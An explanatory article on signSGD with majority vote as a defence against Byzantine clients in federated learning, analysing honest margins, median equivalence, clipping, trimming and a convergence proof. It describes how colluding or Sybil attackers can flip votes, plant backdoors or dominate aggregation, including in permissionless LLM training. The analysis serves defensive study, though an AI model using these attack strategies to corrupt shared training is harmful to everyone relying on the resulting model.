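# SignSGD as a defence against Byzantine workers in federated learning: what the majority-vote argument does and does not guarantee

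## Federated learning, Byzantine workers and the signSGD algorithm

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, such as phones and tablets. A central server sends the current model to the devices, each device uses its own data to compute an update to the model, and the server combines the updates. The server never sees the data, which is good for privacy but means it cannot directly check whether a device computed its update honestly or did the computation at all.

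SignSGD with majority vote ("the vote" for short) is one rule for combining the answers. Each device reports only whether each parameter of the model should go up or down, and the server moves every parameter in the direction that most devices chose. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues designed it to save communication in *signSGD* (2018). A follow-up, *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), also recommended it as protection against faulty or hostile machines, arguing that a vote keeps any single machine from having too much power.

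### Gradients, mini-batches and noise

Training a model means choosing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it makes few errors. Let $x$ be the list of all $d$ parameters and $f(x)$ the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient $g(x)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, whose $i$-th coordinate is the rate at which the loss rises as parameter $i$ increases. Moving a parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its coordinate therefore reduces the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step $x \leftarrow x - \eta\, g(x)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. It stops at a stationary point, where every coordinate of the gradient is zero, but the model at such a point is not guaranteed to be good.

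Computing the exact gradient takes a full pass through the data, which is slow, so in practice a machine estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample. This estimate is called a stochastic gradient, written $\tilde g$, and training with it is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Over many random draws $\tilde g$ averages out to the true gradient, but any one draw differs from it by a random amount, called the noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the noise of a single example.

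When a method keeps only signs, noise matters if it is large enough to push an estimate across zero. Suppose the noise in a coordinate is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true gradient there is 2.0, the estimate almost always has the right sign, but if the true gradient is 0.1, the sign is right only about 58% of the time. The signal-to-noise ratio $S$ is the size of the true gradient in a coordinate divided by the standard deviation of a worker's estimate of it. The sign accuracy $p$ is the probability that an honest worker's sign matches the true one. In the second example, $S$ is 0.2 and $p$ is about 0.58.

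### One round, and why the mean is fragile

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google coined the term federated learning and described how a training round works. The server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients. Each chosen client computes an update from its own data and sends it back, and the server applies the updates and repeats the process. In their baseline, FedSGD, each client sends one gradient. In their main algorithm, FedAvg, each client takes many gradient steps locally and sends the resulting parameters. In both, the server averages what the clients send, giving more weight to clients with more data.

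Averaging gradients works well as long as every worker is honest. A worker is any machine that computes gradients on its own data, and in federated learning it is usually called a "client". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one dishonest worker is enough to break the average. They call such a worker "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may do anything. A Byzantine worker may send garbage from a stalled process or a message designed to do harm.

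The proof takes one line. Let $M$ workers send the vectors $V_1, \dots, V_M$, and let the last worker be Byzantine. The attacker picks any target vector $U$ and sends

$$V_M = M\,U - (V_1 + \dots + V_{M-1}).$$

The honest vectors cancel, and the mean is exactly $U$. Suppose four honest clients report 1.8, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.4 for some coordinate, which sum to 8. An attacker who controls a fifth client can make the mean −3 by sending $5 \times (-3) - 8 = -23$. The same attack works on any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero, including those in FedSGD and FedAvg. The server could set that weight to zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues remark, it would first have to find out which worker is Byzantine.

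An attacker must know what the honest workers sent to hit a target exactly, but can do damage without knowing it. In their follow-up paper, Bernstein and colleagues point out that a faulty worker can corrupt an entire model just by sending an infinite gradient.

A server therefore needs something other than a fixed weighted sum to tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which keeps the one vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses a rule based on the geometric median, a multi-dimensional version of the ordinary median. The proof does not apply to the majority vote either, and the vote is by far the simplest of these rules.

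### The vote, step by step

One round goes like this:

1. Every worker $m$ computes a mini-batch gradient $\tilde g_m$ at the current parameters.
2. It sends the server the sign of each coordinate, +1 or −1, and nothing else.
3. The server adds up the signs in each coordinate and sends every worker the sign of each total.
4. Every worker moves each parameter by $\eta$ against the majority sign.

As a formula:

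$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_m)\Big]$$

This made-up example has three parameters and five clients, the last of which is an attacker. Each cell shows the number a client holds and the vote it casts.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Client 1 | 1.8, votes + | −0.9, votes − | 0.4, votes + |
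| Client 2 | 2.3, votes + | −0.2, votes − | −0.3, votes − |
| Client 3 | 1.5, votes + | 0.3, votes + | 0.6, votes + |
| Client 4 | 2.4, votes + | −0.8, votes − | −0.1, votes − |
| Client 5 (attacker) | −1000, votes − | 1000, votes + | −1000, votes − |
| Mean of the five numbers | −198.4 | 199.7 | −199.9 |
| Total of the five votes | +3 | −1 | −1 |

The mean is very large and has the wrong sign in all three coordinates. The majority vote gives the correct sign in the first two. It gives the wrong sign in the third because the true gradient there is small, noise has split the honest clients two against two, and the attacker breaks the tie. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the default that Bernstein and colleagues suggest, the first parameter falls by 0.0001 and the other two rise by 0.0001.

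The vote can also tie when the number of workers is even. In the original paper, Bernstein and colleagues sketch a variant in which workers abstain when a gradient's sign is uncertain, and the server leaves a parameter unchanged when too few workers agree.

They also introduced a version with momentum, Signum. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients,

$$v_m \leftarrow \beta\, v_m + (1-\beta)\,\tilde g_m,$$

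and sends the sign of $v_m$ instead of the sign of $\tilde g_m$. With the usual $\beta = 0.9$ the newest gradient counts for a tenth of the average, and with $\beta = 0$ Signum turns back into signSGD. The difference is easy to lose sight of when reading the evidence. In the follow-up paper Bernstein and colleagues proved their theorem about attackers with momentum switched off, and then ran their main robustness experiments with Signum.

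### Compression came first

In ordinary distributed SGD, each of the $M$ workers sends $d$ gradient values to the server and receives $d$ back. Each value normally takes 32 bits, so a round takes $64Md$ bits. Majority vote sends one bit per coordinate each way, or $2Md$ bits, which is 32 times fewer. Bernstein and colleagues considered having the server send back the sum of the workers' signs for each coordinate, but a sum over many workers does not fit into one bit, so the server sends back only its sign.

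Sending only the signs of the gradient saves a phone a lot of upload time. One image model that McMahan and colleagues trained has about 1.66 million parameters, so a full-precision gradient is about 6.7 megabytes, and they assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second at best. At that speed, the signs would take about 0.2 seconds to send, instead of nearly seven for the full gradient. The gain is smaller on fast hardware. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on 7 to 15 cloud machines, communication was often about four times faster than with a standard library, but total training time fell by only roughly 25%, and accuracy on test images was slightly worse.

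Seide and colleagues had already used one-bit gradients in 2014 to train speech-recognition networks, with a correction that fed the rounding errors back into later updates. Bernstein and colleagues left out the correction and proved convergence without it.

Plain signSGD never caught on for training large models. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers for language models, calls it mainly a conceptual baseline. The default is still AdamW, which rescales each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. The sign-based method that did catch on is Lion, which takes the sign of a momentum-like average. *SignMuon* (2026) likewise uses signSGD as one of its baselines, in half-hour training runs on models such as GPT-2 XL. This does not settle whether the majority vote is a good defence in federated learning, where upload speed and hostile clients matter more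 than they do inside one company's cluster.

### What the attackers know

The majority vote's robustness depends heavily on what the attackers know. Of the $M$ workers, $H$ are honest and $B$ are attackers, so the attackers' share is $\alpha = B/M$.

A blind attacker computes an honest estimate $\tilde g$ and multiplies each coordinate by a number it chose before seeing $\tilde g$, so it cannot target the coordinates where a false vote would do the most damage. It can reverse the estimate by multiplying everything by −1, scramble it with random signs, or exaggerate it by multiplying by a million. Bernstein and colleagues defined this class as a model of network faults and acknowledge that it is not the most general one. Their convergence theorem holds for any $\alpha$ below one half, but only against blind attackers.

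Omniscient colluding attackers are far stronger. In *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) assume that these attackers know the true gradient, the gradients of all the honest workers and the present and past values of the loss, and that they can agree on their votes before sending them. Only future values of the loss are hidden from them. This is close to what Blanchard and colleagues meant by "Byzantine" in 2017, and a claim of "Byzantine fault tolerance" ought to hold against such attackers.

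The term "sign-flipping attack" covers different attacks, depending on which sign is flipped. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes sign-flipping as a commonly encountered attack and, like many papers, uses it as a test. In the experiments of Bernstein and colleagues, each attacker reverses the sign of its own noisy gradient estimate, which makes it a blind attacker. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), the attackers compute the gradient over the whole training set and send the opposite of its sign.

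These attacks differ greatly in strength when gradients are noisy. With $p = 0.58$ again, 20 honest workers produce on average $20 \times (0.58 - 0.42) = 3.2$ more right votes than wrong ones. Five attackers who reverse their own estimates are wrong 58% of the time and right the other 42%, so they reduce this lead by only 0.8 on average. If they reverse the true gradient instead, they are always wrong and reduce the lead by 5, which gives the wrong sign an average majority of 1.8 votes. A reported tolerance of "sign-flipping" therefore means little unless we know which gradient the attackers reversed.

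Real attackers may fall somewhere in between. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Mengoli and colleagues had the attackers take a private majority vote over their own gradient estimates and then all send the opposite of the result. The result of the private vote approximates the true gradient, which no one knows.

### Data centres and phones

Most theorems about the majority vote assume conditions closer to those in a data centre than to those in a population of phones. Bernstein and colleagues assume that every honest worker has an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient, as if all of them drew their examples from one shared pool. In their setup, every worker computes one gradient in every round, and the model then takes one step. *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025) still assumes that each node has an unbiased estimate of a common gradient.

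Federated learning breaks each of these conditions. In McMahan and colleagues' account, a defining feature is that each client's data reflect one person's use of one device, so a client's own loss may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall loss, and an honest client may have good reason to vote against the majority. Some clients also hold far more data than others. FedAvg accounts for this with its weights, but the majority vote counts each client once. The server can sample only clients that are charging and on free wi-fi, and the hours when they are tend to differ between speakers of American and British English.

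Local training changes the algorithm itself. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it reports. It can then send the sign of the total change in its parameters, but this is not the sign of a gradient at the model the server sent out. Signum has a further difficulty because its running average assumes that a worker returns round after round, while McMahan and colleagues expected a device to join only a few rounds a day. They listed clients that send corrupted updates among the problems a deployed system must solve, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

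## What taking the sign limits, and what it leaves unlimited

The vote's update formula takes a sign twice. Taking the sign of each client's gradient limits that client to adding +1 or −1 to the total for any parameter. Taking the sign of the total keeps any parameter from moving by more than η in a round, even if every client is an attacker. But each attacker votes on every parameter, and neither sign limits how many parameters the attackers can push the wrong way.

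### The honest margin

On any one coordinate, the honest margin is the number of honest votes on the larger side minus the number on the smaller side. If $B$ attackers all join the smaller side, they cut the lead by $B$, so they can reverse the result only if the honest margin is smaller than $B$. If the honest margin equals $B$, the vote ties, which cannot happen when the total number of workers $M$ is odd.

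This rule holds for any noise, any data and any amount of collusion, because it only counts votes. It protects the sign that the honest majority votes for, but that sign can be wrong.

The rule needs a server that rejects any message other than +1 or −1. If the server simply adds up the numbers it receives, an attacker can send −1000 and outweigh many honest workers, as it could with a mean. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this by packing each sign into a single bit, so that any string of $d$ bits is a valid vote. The check is harder under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the server then cannot inspect individual updates. It would need range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within allowed limits, and the paper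 describes efficient ones as an open research problem. Majority vote under secure aggregation would need the same kind of proof.

Suppose ten honest clients have a gradient of +0.1 in some coordinate and one attacker sends −1000. The mean is $(10 \times 0.1 - 1000)/11 \approx -90.8$, but the vote is 10 to 1 for plus. If there are instead nine honest clients, split 5 to 4 for plus, two attackers can vote minus and win 6 to 5. The table shows how many attackers it takes to reverse each possible split of nine honest clients.

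| Honest votes | Honest margin | Attackers needed | Their share of all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 8–1 | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| 7–2 | 5 | 6 | 40% |
| 6–3 | 3 | 4 | 31% |
| 5–4 | 1 | 2 | 18% |

The familiar claim that the vote withstands any minority of attackers is true of a single coordinate only when the honest workers are unanimous. In their original paper, Bernstein and colleagues compared the vote to decoding a repetition code, in which a sender transmits the same bit many times and the receiver takes the majority. Decoding fails when more than half of the copies are wrong, whatever the cause. Honest mistakes and hostile votes both count toward that half, so how many attackers the vote can tolerate depends on the sign accuracy $p$ of the honest workers.

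### A vote on every parameter, and a full step every time

An attacker casts $d$ votes in each round, one per parameter, which comes to 1.66 million for the image model mentioned earlier. Two attackers can decide every coordinate in which the honest margin is 1 in the same round, because a vote in one coordinate does not restrict their votes in the others.

Reversing a coordinate moves the parameter by η in the wrong direction instead of η in the right one. For a small learning rate, the loss changes in one round by about

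$$-\eta\,\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{right}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} |g_i|\Big),$$

so each reversal costs $2\eta|g_i|$. In the three-parameter example from the previous section, the true gradient was (2.0, −0.5, 0.1) and the attacker reversed only the third coordinate. The loss still fell by about 2.4η, compared with 2.6η if all three signs had been right.

Honest clients disagree most where the true gradient is small compared with the noise. If the gradient is also small in absolute terms, reversing its sign does little harm, which counts in favour of the vote. But a gradient can be large in absolute terms and still small compared with the noise. A gradient of 2.0 with a noise of 10 has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a gradient of 0.1 with a noise of 0.5, so both are equally easy to reverse, but reversing the first does twenty times as much harm.

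Taking the sign also discards information that a server could use to detect an attack. An attacker who holds −0.0001 casts the same vote as one who holds −1000, so it gains nothing by exaggerating and its message need not look unusual. The same effect appears in a related method, *RSA*, in which Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) let workers send arbitrary messages and proved that the final error depends on the number of Byzantine workers. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) notes that a malicious message barely different from the server's own parameters still shifts every dimension in RSA by the full fixed amount. RSA ended with a larger error than the ADMM method when the attacker sent tiny values, though both ended with no error when it sent huge ones.

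Taking the sign also discards the magnitudes of honest clients' gradients. Bernstein and colleagues saw an advantage in this when a few coordinates are extremely noisy, because those coordinates would dominate the step in ordinary SGD. They also saw a disadvantage, because signSGD moves parameters with tiny gradients as far as any others, even in directions where the loss curves sharply.

Each of the $d$ parameters moves by η, so every step has length $\eta\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.13 for the 1.66-million-parameter model at η = 0.0001. In ordinary gradient descent the steps shrink as the gradient does, but here they stay the same length until someone lowers η. *RoFL* (2021) warns that a fixed limit on the size of an update gives an attacker more influence later in training, because honest updates usually shrink as a model converges. The vote has a similar fixed limit built in. Small steps also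 add up over many rounds, so attackers who win the same coordinate 10,000 times in a row at η = 0.0001 move that parameter by 1.

### The vote is the sign of a median

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, showed that the vote is a median in disguise. Take the coordinate-wise median of the workers' gradients, which is the ordinary median in each coordinate separately. If $M$ is odd and the median is not zero, then

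$$\operatorname{sign}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_m)\Big] = \operatorname{sign}\big[\operatorname{median}(\tilde g_1,\dots,\tilde g_M)\big].$$

If none of the $M$ values in a coordinate is zero, the majority vote equals the sign of their median. When the values are sorted, $(M-1)/2$ of them lie on either side of the median. If the median is positive, so are all the values above it, which makes at least $(M+1)/2$ positive values, a majority, so the vote is positive. If the median is negative, the same argument applies to the values below it.

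In the first 11-client example, the median is +0.1. In the second, the two attackers have the two lowest values, so the median, which is the sixth-lowest value overall, is the fourth-lowest honest value. It is negative because four honest clients voted minus. This is another case of the honest-margin rule. According to Chen and colleagues, attackers can at most shift a median from the middle honest value to another honest value in the ordering.

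The vote therefore inherits the median's resistance to outliers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared distance between the median and the honest mean by κ times the variance of the honest values, with

$$\kappa = 4\left(1+\frac{B}{M-2B}\right)^2.$$

The vote therefore has the same sign as the honest mean in any coordinate where that mean is more than $\sqrt{\kappa}$ honest standard deviations from zero. This threshold is about 2.7 standard deviations when a fifth of the clients are attackers, and 6 when two fifths are. *Fixing by Mixing* also proves that no aggregation rule can have a bound of this kind once half of the clients are attackers, so the 50% limit is not specific to the vote.

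*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives a weaker bound for the same median, which grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and describes this as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules. The two bounds differ largely because they measure error in different units. Squared errors add up over coordinates in the same way as variances, so $d$ cancels when both sides of the bound are squared, but not when the bound uses plain distances.

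Resistance to outliers does not help when the honest values fall on both sides of zero. *Fall of Empires* (2019) studies the worst case, in which honest workers outnumber attackers by exactly one. The attackers can move the median to the smallest honest value, which has the wrong sign if the noise is large enough. This gets easier as training approaches a stationary point. By the identity, the same attack works on the vote. With six honest workers and five attackers, one wrong vote from an honest worker is enough to flip the result. If each honest worker is right 90% of the time, at least one of the six is wrong in 47% of votes.

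The vote also inherits the median's bias, which causes error even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues give an example with three workers whose losses are $(x-1)^2/2$, $(x-2)^2/2$ and $(x-10)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest at $x = 13/3 \approx 4.33$. But at any $x$ between 2 and 10, two of the three workers vote to decrease $x$, so $x$ settles near 2, where the mean gradient is still about −2.33. The third worker has no more effect than it would if its loss were lowest at 3, so the vote can serve clients with unusual data poorly.

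Noise can produce the same bias even if all workers share the same data. Bernstein and colleagues describe a gradient estimate that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is +4.1, but its sign is negative 90% of the time. Adding honest workers makes the majority wrong more often, and with 11 of them it is wrong in 99.97% of rounds.

### Clipping and trimming

Two other common defences limit a client's influence while keeping some information about the size of its gradient.

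Norm clipping shortens any client update longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, without changing its direction. The server replaces each update Δ by $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert/C)$, where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the update's length, and then averages as usual. *FedGraM* (2025) describes this defence as widely used in practice.

The trimmed mean works on one coordinate at a time. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average of the values left after the server removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β. If β is at least the attackers' share α, any attacker's value that remains lies between two honest ones. But the server also discards extreme honest values, and it has to guess α in advance, which the vote does not require.

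The next table applies each rule to a model with one parameter. In case A, ten honest clients hold +0.1 and one attacker sends −1000. In case B, five honest clients hold +0.5, four hold −0.1, and two attackers send −1000 each.

| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest clients only | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Plain mean | −90.8 | −181.6 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then mean | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Clipping at 2, then mean | −0.09 | −0.17 |
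| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Vote | plus, 10 to 1 | minus, 6 to 5 |

Clipping at 0.5 and trimming both get case B right because they account for the larger gradients of the five clients on the plus side. The median and the vote get it wrong. Clipping at 2 fails in both cases because the limit is twenty times the size of an honest gradient in case A and four times the largest honest one in case B. The vote has no such limit to tune, although η still determines how much damage each wrong vote does.

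Clipping also differs from voting in that it limits the length of a client's whole update, not its influence on each parameter. If the limit is 1, a client that spreads its update evenly over $d$ parameters contributes only $1/\sqrt{d}$ to each, but it can also put the full length on one parameter. Suppose 14 honest clients agree perfectly and spread their updates evenly over more than 196 parameters. A single attacker that puts its whole update on one parameter will outweigh all 14 of them there. Voting prevents this by giving every client one equal vote on each parameter, but it also lets an attacker cast a full vote on every parameter at once.

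How well clipping works depends heavily on the length limit. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the median length of past updates, because a malicious minority cannot control it. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) objects that a malicious update clipped to the median length can still be longer than some honest ones.

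Tests of clipping against attackers who know the limit disagree. They mostly concern backdoors, attacks that make a model fail on chosen inputs while it works normally on others. Sun and colleagues ran an experiment on handwritten digits in which one of the 30 clients in each round was an attacker. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, and a limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. But *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that one attacker who scaled its update exactly to the limit broke the defence at every limit that left the model usable. This later result deserves more weight, because Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the best one possible under a limit. Limiting the size of a message, even to a vote of ±1, does not settle how much harm an attacker can do within the limit.

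Theory slightly favours trimming over the median. Let each of $M$ workers hold $n$ examples from one common distribution. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean finds the best parameters with an error of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nM}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $d$. No algorithm can do better than this order. The median has an extra term of order $1/n$, which is the bias again: adding workers does not reduce it. These results are for the median itself, and the vote keeps only its sign.

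Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) report a much worse result for the vote in *FRL*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with the data divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Their signSGD baseline reached an accuracy of 79.1% without attackers, 39.7% with 10% malicious clients, and 10.0% with 20%, which is no better than guessing. With 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean still reached 56.3%, and their own method, Federated Rank Learning, in which clients rank the connections of a network by importance, fell only from 85.3% to 79.0%.

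Mozaffari and colleagues credit their result to the small, discrete set of messages a client can send and to each client having a single vote. But signSGD has both features. Four connections allow 24 rankings but only 16 sign vectors, and the gap widens with more connections. A likelier explanation is that a ranking forces trade-offs, since moving one connection up moves others down, whereas an attacker sending a sign vector can choose every sign independently. The baseline's collapse may also be partly due to the uneven data.

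### Permissionless training of language models

Some recent projects train language models over the internet with unvetted contributors, the setting where a limit on each contributor matters most. The two described here do not use the majority vote.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays contributors for useful updates, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with it. A validator scores each contribution by how much it reduces the loss on a sample of data, and each round combines the contributions of the 15 highest-scoring peers. The server-side rule takes the sign only once, after adding the contributions together, partly to control the length of the step and partly to let latecomers catch up by replaying signed updates.

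That scheme takes the sign of the sum, as majority vote does, but not the sign of each contribution. Lidin and colleagues found that this was not enough, because one peer could still dominate the sum by scaling up its contribution, and might do so before its score had time to fall. They therefore rescale every contribution to length 1 before adding. In their experience this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, and in simulations with only cooperative peers it did not slow convergence. They expected honest contributions to have similar lengths because they assumed that all peers train on random samples of the same data. Phones in federated learning would not satisfy that assumption.

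The successor project, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), dropped the sign altogether and trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer takes 30 training steps on its own machines, then sends a heavily compressed version of the total change. The system scales the contributions relative to their median length, so that no single peer can dominate, and averages them. Both projects limit the overall length of each peer's contribution rather than giving the peer one equal vote on each parameter.

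Whether each client gets a budget or a vote, the limit applies per registered client, and one person may register many times. Lidin and colleagues list duplicate registrations among the problems they had to solve. Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data and checks whether its update helps more on that data than on a random sample. This exposes peers that copy another peer's update.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested cases where such fake clients, known as Sybils, make up half of the total or more. Taking the median returned the Sybils' values, and clipping to the median length also failed, because with 15 Sybils the median length was a Sybil's. The vote would fail too, since 10 honest clients cannot outvote 15 Sybils. The paper proposes verifying identities before anyone can take part.

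## The proof for a minority of blind attackers

The vote withstands every possible minority of attackers only in coordinates where the honest workers are unanimous. Honest workers often disagree, but Bernstein and colleagues proved in their follow-up paper that training still converges for any attacker share α below one half. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers only blind attackers, which do not know which vote is wrong and so sometimes vote correctly by accident.

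### The premises

The theorem needs all of the following:

1. The loss has a lower bound $f^*$, so it cannot fall forever.
2. The loss is smooth. If parameter $i$ moves by a small amount δ, the loss changes by what the gradient predicts, give or take at most $L_i\delta^2/2$.
3. Every worker has an independent, unbiased estimate of the same true gradient, and one example's noise in coordinate $i$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma_i$. This holds if all workers sample from a common pool of data.
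4. The noise in each coordinate is unimodal and symmetric, meaning that its distribution has a single peak and the same shape on both sides of it.
5. Fewer than half of the workers are attackers, and each attacker multiplies its own gradient estimate by numbers it chose before seeing that estimate.
6. Workers use no momentum, and each worker's batch size $n$ equals the total number of rounds $K$. The learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{(f_0 - f^*)/(\lVert L\rVert_1 K)}$, where $f_0$ is the starting loss and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates.

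The proof assumes that the objective is smooth and bounded below, which is standard in optimisation theory. From its first step, it also depends on an assumption about the shape of the noise, which Bernstein and colleagues say is not standard.

### Why the vote is right on average

Take one coordinate where the true gradient is not zero. An honest worker gets the sign wrong when the noise is larger than the gradient and points the other way. Because the noise is symmetric, only half of the large deviations point the wrong way. An inequality that Gauss published in 1823 limits how often a random number with a single peak lands far from that peak. Together they give a bound on the sign accuracy $p$ in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio $S$:

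$$1-p \;\le\; \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S^2} & \text{if } S > \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3} \approx 1.15,\\[2mm] \dfrac12 - \dfrac{S}{2\sqrt3} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

So $p$ is at least one half however noisy the gradient is, and above one half whenever $S$ is above zero. At $S = 0.2$, the bound guarantees that $p$ is at least about 0.56, and for Gaussian noise $p$ is 0.58.

Now consider a blind attacker. The server sees only signs, so the size of the attacker's multipliers makes no difference. If it leaves its sign alone, its vote is right with probability $p$. If it randomises the sign, the vote is right half the time, and if it reverses the sign, the vote is right with probability $1-p$. Since $p$ is at least one half, reversing everything is the worst it can do. The expected share of correct votes is then

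$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p) \;=\; \tfrac12 + (1-2\alpha)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose a fraction $α$ of the workers attack by flipping their own sign estimates, and each worker's estimate is correct with probability $p$ before any flipping. The expected share of correct votes is then $(1-α)p + α(1-p)$. This is above one half whenever $p$ is above one half and $α$ is below one half, because each attacker cancels one honest worker on average. With $p = 0.58$ and a fifth of the workers attacking, 54.8% of votes are correct on average.

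### From wrong votes to a convergence rate

Being right on average is not enough, because a majority can still come out wrong by chance. Each vote, honest or hostile, has the same variance $p(1-p)$, so the number of correct votes has variance $M p(1-p)$. The attackers have cancelled part of the honest signal, but all $M$ workers still contribute noise. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that a random number falls below its mean by a given amount, using only its variance. Applied to the count of correct votes, and combined with Gauss's bound, it gives

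$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt{M}\,S}.$$

This bound is loose. With 20 honest workers, 5 attackers and $S = 0.2$, it comes to 1.67, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With Gaussian noise, the majority is wrong about 31% of the time.

The proof works anyway, because what matters is the expected damage. A wrong majority in coordinate $i$ costs about $2\eta|g_i|$ in loss, and $S$ is $|g_i|$ divided by the noise. Multiplying the cost by the probability cancels $|g_i|$, which leaves an expected cost of at most

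$$\frac{2\eta\,\sigma_i}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt{nM}}.$$

A coordinate's sign is more likely to be wrong when its gradient is small, but the error then does less damage, so the expected damage has the same upper bound for small and large gradients. The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from averaging over a batch of $n$ examples.

What remains is bookkeeping. In each round the expected loss falls by at least $\eta\lVert g\rVert_1$, minus the damage from wrong majorities, minus at most $\eta^2\lVert L\rVert_1/2$ for curvature. The total fall over $K$ rounds cannot exceed $f_0 - f^*$. Adding up the rounds and inserting the chosen η and $n$ gives the theorem, here written in terms of rounds:

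$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt K}\left[\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert_1}{\sqrt M} + \sqrt{\lVert L\rVert_1\,(f_0-f^*)}\right].$$

The average size of the gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as training gets longer, so training gets close to stationary points, which may or may not be good models. The attackers affect only the noise term, which they multiply by $1/(1-2\alpha)$. With the attackers' share held fixed, offsetting this increase requires multiplying the total number of workers by $1/(1-2\alpha)^2$.

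| Attackers' share α | Factor 1/(1−2α) | Workers needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 2 | 4× |
| 3 of 7 (43%) | 7 | 49× |
| 49% | 50 | 2,500× |

This theorem is "robust up to 50%" in the sense that its bound stays finite, but the bound becomes very weak well before 50%. With seven workers, Gaussian noise and $S = 0.2$ again, the majority is right 67% of the time if all seven are honest. If three of them reverse their estimates, it is right 52.5% of the time, so the server would do better to use a single honest worker, who is right 58% of the time. Expected progress in that coordinate depends on how much more often the majority is right than wrong, so it drops to about a seventh of its value with seven honest workers, which is roughly consistent with the table.

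The proof also requires large batches. A run of 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 examples per worker in every round, for a total of 100 million gradient computations per worker. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds and sixteen times as many gradient computations. Bernstein and colleagues point out that large batches reduce communication, but that workers may not be able to process them in reasonable time. A phone with 600 examples cannot fill a batch of 10,000 without repeating its data many times.

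### When the noise has the wrong shape

Symmetry and a single peak do different jobs in the proof, and a known example shows what goes wrong without each.

The previous section's gradient estimate, which is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, has strongly lopsided noise, and its $p$ is only 0.1. Blind attackers who reverse their estimates would help here, because they would be right 90% of the time. Whenever $p$ is below one half, reversing makes an attacker's vote more likely to be correct, so it is no longer the worst blind attack.

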